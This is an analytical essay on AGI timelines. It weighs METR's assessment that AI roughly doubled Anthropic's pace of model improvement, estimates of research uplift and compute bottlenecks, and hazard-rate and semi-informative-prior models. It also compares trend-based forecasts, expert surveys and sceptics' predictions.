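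An agent that can write training code can also run experiments with it by launching the code, monitoring it and trying again. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The task suits AI because a program can time every attempt. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already tuned the code they depend on, so the result doesn't show that the company now trains its models 52 times as cheaply.

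Choosing what to try is the hardest step of research to hand over to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure does not measure how often Claude sets the direction, because a model may lead work without having decided that it was worth doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this kind of number, along with how well people oversee their AI agents and how the laboratories divide their computing power.

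The steps form a loop because a better model does more of the work on its successor. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces a more capable model. Progress will keep accelerating only if the three stages together are strong enough.

Suppose people make an improvement worth one unit, AI uses it to make a further improvement worth *r* units, and each later round is *r* times the size of the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so AI doubles the value of the original improvement while the rounds shrink toward zero. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last until something else stops the process. The fifth reason doesn't depend on *r* being above 1. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast if AI automates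 the research, even without continuing acceleration, and a speed-up of that size would bring AGI closer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying Anthropic from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not ask to try unreleased models themselves, but saw the models' scores and the dates on which most employees gained access. Those dates are useful because a model can speed up research for months before the public hears of it.

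METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

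The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The ratio could also be too high because Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025.

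Unreleased models also lie above the old trend, which strengthens the case for a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and then improved at the old rate.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

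The 80% figure is the weakest number in the assessment. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute, which could put the share below half, is also unresolved. METR had evidence for its guess, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the disagreement.

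Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In August, the company's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate review, METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are only partial confirmation, because both organisations relied on Anthropic's internal data, but they make it less likely that the doubling comes from METR's choice of statistical method.

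We can estimate the effect of AI alone by splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2. AI's 80% share gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and everything else gives 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put AI's part at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Taking 80% of the extra pace instead gives 1.8, so the method of splitting hardly matters. Changing the inputs has a much larger effect. If AI's share is only half, its factor falls to 1.4, and if the overall acceleration is 1.3 instead of 2, with AI's share still at 80%, its factor is about 1.2.

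### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling each researcher's work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) derives the necessary uplift, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up human work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's derivation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic calls improvements in that efficiency "compute multipliers". When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so the algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.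 If compute used to contribute only half as much as efficiency, the algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

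If compute grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The formula from Greenblatt that Tadepalli used gives labour slightly more weight, so doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour and tripling it takes 7.4 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that moves at twice its old speed reaches next year's harder problems in six months, but it has hired only six months' worth of new staff. AI has to make up the shortfall, which grows as long as the faster pace continues. Cotra guesses that after several months of accelerated progress the uplift to labour must be about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

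Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the derivation to AI's 80% share, assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally, and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | From AI alone | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
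| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 14 |

It is reasonable to infer a tenfold uplift from a doubling, but the public evidence also fits a threefold uplift. Before the assessment, informed outsiders expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

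### Staff reports and measured uplift

In October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, a figure close to Cotra's. The estimate comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold uplift is an extraordinary claim if it covers all of a researcher's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold uplift would leave the company indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. The article calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this when staff reported it earlier in 2026. Some of those who voted for 12 may have been thinking only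 of their coding, or of tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial can't refute the Slack polls, but it shows that self-reports can be wrong even about whether there is any speed-up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

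Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The value of code does not rise in proportion to its quantity, and some of the code is poor. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

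In another of the notes, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model where coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code makes the researcher 8^(1/3) = 2 times as productive. If the extra code is worth only a fourfold increase, the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive.

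The estimates range from about twofold, based on coding alone, to 12-fold. They could all be roughly right if AI also saves much time on planning experiments, reading results and writing them up, which measures of merged code leave out. Cotra notes that the Slack figure agrees surprisingly well with her tenfold estimate, but each number is uncertain by a factor of several, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Nobody has published a controlled measurement of how much the models of late 2026 speed up research as a whole.

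### Computing power for experiments

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still have to wait for chips. If the hardware is already in use, each further increase in AI labour will speed up research less than the last.

How much less depends on how well labour can replace compute. More careful researchers can design smaller experiments, stop failing runs early and make the code more efficient, all of which get more out of the same chips. Economists measure this by the "elasticity of substitution". Cotra's formula has an elasticity of 1, which means that enough extra labour can produce any speed-up at all. With an elasticity of ½ and equal weights, the formula becomes

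pace = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute).

If compute stays at 1, the pace cannot exceed 2, however much labour AI supplies. The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve under these two assumptions and one in between.

| How well labour replaces compute | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (elasticity 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| Partly (elasticity ⅔) | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
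| Poorly (elasticity ½) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Davidson concludes from METR's assessment that the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, which some economists have endorsed, are wrong, because labour has accelerated at Anthropic while compute has not, and the pace of progress has still roughly doubled. If a doubling requires algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, the bottom row is hard to defend. But if the true acceleration is 1.4-fold, algorithms need to improve only about 1.8 times as fast, and a tenfold uplift achieves that even in the bottom row.

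The evidence can't yet distinguish the top two rows, which differ modestly at a tenfold uplift and by a factor of three at a hundredfold one. A bottleneck could therefore appear later, and Davidson always considered a late bottleneck the most plausible kind. He also mentions algorithms that help only in larger training runs. If much of the remaining progress depends on these, extra labour would have to wait for bigger data centres as well as for time on existing chips.

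According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding comes from people with unusual access, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. It also covers only one year, while DPiepgrass's forecast extends to 2039.

### Refining known ideas and finding new ones

All of this concerns the speed of research on the current path. DPiepgrass thought that real AGI needs an idea that path lacks, and ChosunOne objected in 2024 that LLMs are terrible at suggesting ideas. A system that reasons unevenly might help researchers refine existing methods ten times faster without helping them find a new one.

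The best evidence against ChosunOne comes from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

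The agents did much more than write code to someone else's plan. They came up with methods, tested them and kept the ones that worked, and so completed every step of the loop within a narrow problem. But people had chosen the ten failures and had a way to measure each one. An agent with a reliable score can make up for poor judgement by trying many things, as AI systems did on the ARC puzzles and in mathematics. The experiment doesn't show whether the methods would work on the largest models, or whether agents could have noticed a failure that nobody had described.

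Judgement matters most when results cannot be scored quickly, and models have done badly in such cases. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

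With only 92 pairs, random guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%. Even the best model's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, while the human figure is clearly better. Newer models did no better, although they had improved a great deal at almost everything else. Models also did poorly in METR's test of evaluation design, where its staff found none of their designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

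However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal leads to useful results. Experts often dislike ideas that later transform their field, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. The proposals also concern safety, and ideas for new learning algorithms may be easier to judge because researchers can measure whether a system learns faster.

We can estimate how much poor judgement would slow down a search. Suppose that one of 100 candidate ideas works, and a laboratory tests them in the order a judge ranks them. If the judge prefers the good idea to any given bad one with probability *q*, then on average 99 × (1 − *q*) bad ideas come before it. The laboratory would find the good idea after about 24 tests with the experts' 77%, about 41 with the best model's 60%, and about 50 with random guessing.

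In this example, relying on the model's judgement means running about 1.7 times as many experiments. The extra experiments matter little if AI makes each one many times quicker to prepare and there is spare hardware. If hardware is the limit, the search takes about 1.7 times as long. Poor judgement therefore slows research most when compute for experiments is scarce, so the two main objections to the fifth reason strengthen each other.

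The example also assumes that the working idea is on the list and that a test would reveal it. The 2026 proofs suggest that AI can produce ideas that specialists had missed, at least where a proof settles the question. Learning on the job is harder to test. A new method might look no better than existing ones after a day but much better after three months, in which case each trial would take three months however fast the code was written. Researchers could use shorter tests, such as learning an unfamiliar game, but they might select methods that work only over short periods.

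AI may help people find the missing idea without thinking of it itself. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. ChosunOne's objection doesn't apply here, because people supply the ideas and the judgement. This argument is the best-supported version of the fifth reason, and it requires only what quasi-AGI can already do.

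METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". For now, researchers still choose which ideas to try and how to use the time that AI saves them. If they spend it on raising scores for well-specified tasks, as competition between laboratories encourages, Anthropic's models could keep improving at twice the old rate without getting any closer to learning a job over several months.

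## Turning the reasons into a range of years

DPiepgrass predicted that real AGI would arrive in 1 to 15 years but didn't say how likely that was. We could read the prediction as near-certain or as slightly better than even odds. If there is still no AGI in 2039, the prediction will clearly have failed only on the first reading. To compare it with other forecasts, we have to attach probabilities to it, and the ones below are our own illustrations.

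### Two ranges with different shapes

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard, because its chance of decaying tomorrow doesn't depend on its age. A car's chance of breaking down rises as it wears out. If the hazard is constant at *h* per year, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*).

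| Hazard per year | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 15 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 69 years |
| 5% | 5% | 53% | 14 years |
| 15% | 14% | 90% | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 26% | 99% | 2.3 years |

A hazard of 15% fits "1 to 15 years" well, with 14% of the probability before the range, about three-quarters inside it and 10% after it. The range therefore looks like a forecast of a discovery that could come at any time. Such a forecast also implies that the next year is always the most likely one.

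The forecast for quasi-AGI, 2 to 6 years, differs in that its upper end is only three times its lower end and it gives almost no chance of immediate success. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, suits it. This distribution arises when many uncertain factors multiply, as when someone extrapolates a growth rate. If we take 2 to 6 years as an 80% interval, with 10% of the probability on each side, the median is √(2 × 6) ≈ 3.5 years.

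Under this distribution, quasi-AGI had a 0.2% chance of arriving in the first year and a 22% chance of arriving by December 2026. If it hadn't arrived by then, it would have a 37% chance of arriving in the following year. This yearly chance rises because the models get closer to the goal each year, whereas a researcher waiting for an unknown idea may be no closer after five years of failure.

### What two and a half years without AGI change

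With a constant hazard of 15% a year, the chance of AGI by December 2026 was 31%, so its absence is unsurprising. The median wait is still 4.6 years, as it was in 2024. The median date has therefore moved from early 2029 to mid-2031, and the chance of AGI by mid-2039 has fallen from 90% to 85%.

A forecast that treats the 15% annual rate as known will always put AGI 4.6 years away, even though this may look like an excuse. But DPiepgrass could only have guessed that rate. If the true rate might be much lower, each year without AGI is some evidence that it is lower, and the expected wait should grow.

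Someone forecasting from a trend has to consider more than whether the event has happened. If they think quasi-AGI hasn't arrived, and the lognormal distribution was right, they should now expect it in about 1.4 years instead of the original 3.5. But they can also check whether models have improved as quickly as expected, and should change the date if they haven't. A year of measured progress can change a trend forecast much more than the absence of AGI can change a forecast that depends on finding an unknown idea.

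### How the five reasons affect the hazard

For a search, we can write the hazard roughly as

ideas tested per year × chance that a tested idea works.

Most of DPiepgrass's reasons change one of these two numbers.

| Reason | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|
| Heavy funding | Raises the number of tests, with diminishing returns |
| One breakthrough is enough | Lets the hazard be high from the start |
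| Open publication | Makes more of the tests new ones |
| Many routes | Raises the chance that a test succeeds, unless the routes share an obstacle |
| Help from quasi-AGI | Raises the number of tests once quasi-AGI exists |

The second reason has the largest effect on the lower end of the range. If AGI needs two ideas in succession instead of one, each with a 15% annual hazard, the chance of AGI within a year falls from 14% to 1%, and the chance within 15 years falls from 90% to 66%.

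The effect of each reason depends on the others, so we can't give each a fixed number of percentage points and add them up. Suppose the hazard starts at 4%, and money and AI assistance would each double the number of tests. If their effects are independent, they multiply, and the hazard becomes 16%. If both are limited by the same supply of chips, the hazard may rise much less. Counting funding and quasi-AGI separately also risks some double-counting, since funding is a large part of why quasi-AGI exists.

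More tests don't help if nobody has thought of the right kind of idea. If there is a 30% chance that a missing idea will block AGI for decades, and the hazard is otherwise 15% a year, the chance of AGI within 15 years is about 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. To justify 90%, DPiepgrass would need to be confident that no such idea is missing, and none of the five reasons establishes that.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

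Davidson (2021) developed a formal version of this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort the field was making and that it had not yet built AGI. He asked what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

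The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years of failure, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year. With 64 years of failure by 2020, that chance is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is 20%. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project.

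Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a more realistic starting chance, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year becomes

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly one holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

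To choose *N*, Davidson looked at how long comparable achievements had taken. Eleven ambitious goals of serious scientific fields, for instance, took a median of 75 years to achieve. He settled on 1/300, within a plausible range of 1/1000 to 1/100. With *v* at 1, the 64 failures lower 1/300 to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

The estimate rises if we count effort instead of years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8% if each 1% increase in total research work counts as a trial, and 15% if each 1% increase in the largest training run does. These estimates are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of compute were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many trials. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

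Davidson's method already includes much of DPiepgrass's first reason, since it counts researchers and compute, but even its most generous published setting gives only 28% by 2036. DPiepgrass's 15% a year is about 55 times Davidson's 1/364. Since growing effort alone can't account for that difference, it must come from a belief that little is missing, which is the kind of evidence Davidson deliberately excluded.

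He listed that exclusion as a weakness, and thought it made his near-term numbers too high because the AI of 2021 was nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the same exclusion is a reason to think such numbers too low. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* made a more basic objection, that the method is useless because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning. The objection has some force, since the answer depends mostly on the probability assigned to that trial. But the method does show how far to lower an estimate after years without AGI. If we treat DPiepgrass's 15% as an uncertain starting estimate, two and a half years without AGI lower it to about 11% when *v* is 1 and barely change it when *v* is 10.

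### Forecasts from measured trends

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, extrapolates from what AI systems can do. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team pushed its dates further out during 2025, then pulled them closer again in early 2026, as FutureSearch recounts.

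In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, but AI's benefit to software research was behind schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the group put it at 70–90%.

The group's other forecasts also moved earlier. The table gives the median dates for its coding milestone, the Automated Coder.

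| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) relied mainly on METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Both forecasters had come to think that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced this to one year.

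In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods based on AI company revenue and on AI's uplift to coding. Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder. The date would be about a year later if the current uplift were only 1.2, or early 2030 if the doubling time were ten months.

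The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, whereas Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland evidently took seriously the possibility that the trends would stop short, as DPiepgrass expected LLMs to.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then surprised the group. It implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. It also put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had judged it behind schedule in February.

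On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company with an SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected an SAR soonest, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. Now everyone in the group thought it would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

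| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

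The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Several depend on METR's estimate, and a wide range of values for that estimate fits the public data. Others depend on figures from Anthropic or its staff. In the typical run of the method with the earliest date, AI already chooses experiments as well as a median researcher did in September 2026, but in the TASTE experiment, the newest models did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

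The group also says it could not establish why its earlier model was so wrong. Keeping the runs that match a surprising observation is reasonable, but if the model has the wrong structure, those runs may still give the wrong date. The simple extrapolations depend less on the model, and they mostly point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Still, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also says that Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed that LLMs can't learn on the job, now expects superintelligence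 by 2030.

Mowshowitz thinks many of these forecasters should have updated months sooner, and the record supports him. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise a predicted date later as earlier. The AI Futures Project's three updates in 2026 all went in the same direction, which suggests that the first two were too small. This doesn't show that the third is right, since the same forecasters had moved too far in the other direction during 2025.

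### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Taken together, they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before.

But the survey also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A machine that can do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two answers should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this sensitivity to wording as a general weakness of expert surveys. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part.

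The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. In April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The survey defined AGI as outperforming top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Both this survey and the one from 2023 gave a median about 24 years away, which corresponds to a constant hazard of roughly 3% a year. The panel answered before METR published its assessment, so its members may have changed their forecasts since.

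Lee contrasts this careful definition with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which simply predicts "AGI 2027". Nobody will be able to score that prediction properly, and DPiepgrass's forecast has much the same problem.

These groups have a poor record of forecasting recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but models did so in April.

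The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions worth $1 million each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that someone's forecast for AGI is too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, because they don't think benchmarks measure what matters. It gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as an example. The underestimates count more against sceptics who said that models would fail these particular tests.

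Researchers' opinions could also affect when AGI arrives, because the shortest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### The longer estimates and their record

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that LLMs mostly inherit concepts that people have already formed. In July 2023 he gave one of the more careful long estimates, a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years (TsviBT, 2023, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*). That is a hazard of 0.2% to 1% a year, compared with 15% for DPiepgrass. Benson-Tilsen later wrote that he still held basically the same view.

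The window doesn't close until 2033 at the earliest, but he also described what would surprise him. When Ryan Greenblatt asked for things that AI wouldn't do soon, he named three:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that are as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on its own
- match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data

AI has come closest to the second, by solving open problems in physics and mathematics, though people still usually choose the problems. The first is harder to judge, because proving an old conjecture doesn't necessarily require a new concept. The third apparently hasn't happened. In 2023 he also said he would be fairly impressed if an LLM could tell valid proofs from invalid ones in general, and the best models can now do much more than that. His forecast hasn't been refuted, but it has less support than it did. He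 warned from the start that any specific test might be passable without real understanding.

Other sceptics were more confident. In autumn 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, and was more than 95% sure of that number. This implies a hazard about a thousand times lower than DPiepgrass's. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the writer's stated confidence in it. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and AGI would then have a 10% chance of arriving within seven years, those two figures alone give a 0.5% chance, which is already above 0.1%.

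That forecast runs until 2032, but several of its supporting claims have failed. The writer didn't expect rapid improvement at agentic tasks, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index then rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The writer also said that LLMs had produced no new scientific or theoretical insight, and suggested that they would fail at a video game they had never seen. By November 2026, LLMs had produced such insights and could play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The essay's definition of AGI also requires learning from as few examples as people do, and the writer's scepticism on that point has held up much better.

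The writer also argued that even if someone found a new approach soon, it would be very unlikely to become AGI within seven years. A commenter replied that in 2018 nobody would have believed what language models could do by 2025. The writer answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. Both points are fair, and together they suggest wide uncertainty about how long a new approach would take to produce AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a probability below 0.1%.

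A LessWrong essay of early 2025 made a more moderate case that AGI was more than ten years away. It argued that LLMs had become very good at generating thoughts but were only beginning to learn to assess them. The author expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step of reasoning every few months, and thought it implausible that the length of tasks they could handle would keep doubling at a fixed rate.

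Greenblatt replied that the trend already suggested the amount of software work models could do was doubling about every four months. He thought they could do roughly an hour of work and would reach 64 hours in a little over two years. Because he expected obstacles, he tripled that time to get a median of about seven years for AGI, or early 2032.

Greenblatt was right about the trend. It would have taken the best models to 64 hours by the end of 2026, slightly ahead of his schedule. Tripling the actual time instead would move his median to about mid-2030. The essay's other main claim has held up better, since models still judge their own work poorly.
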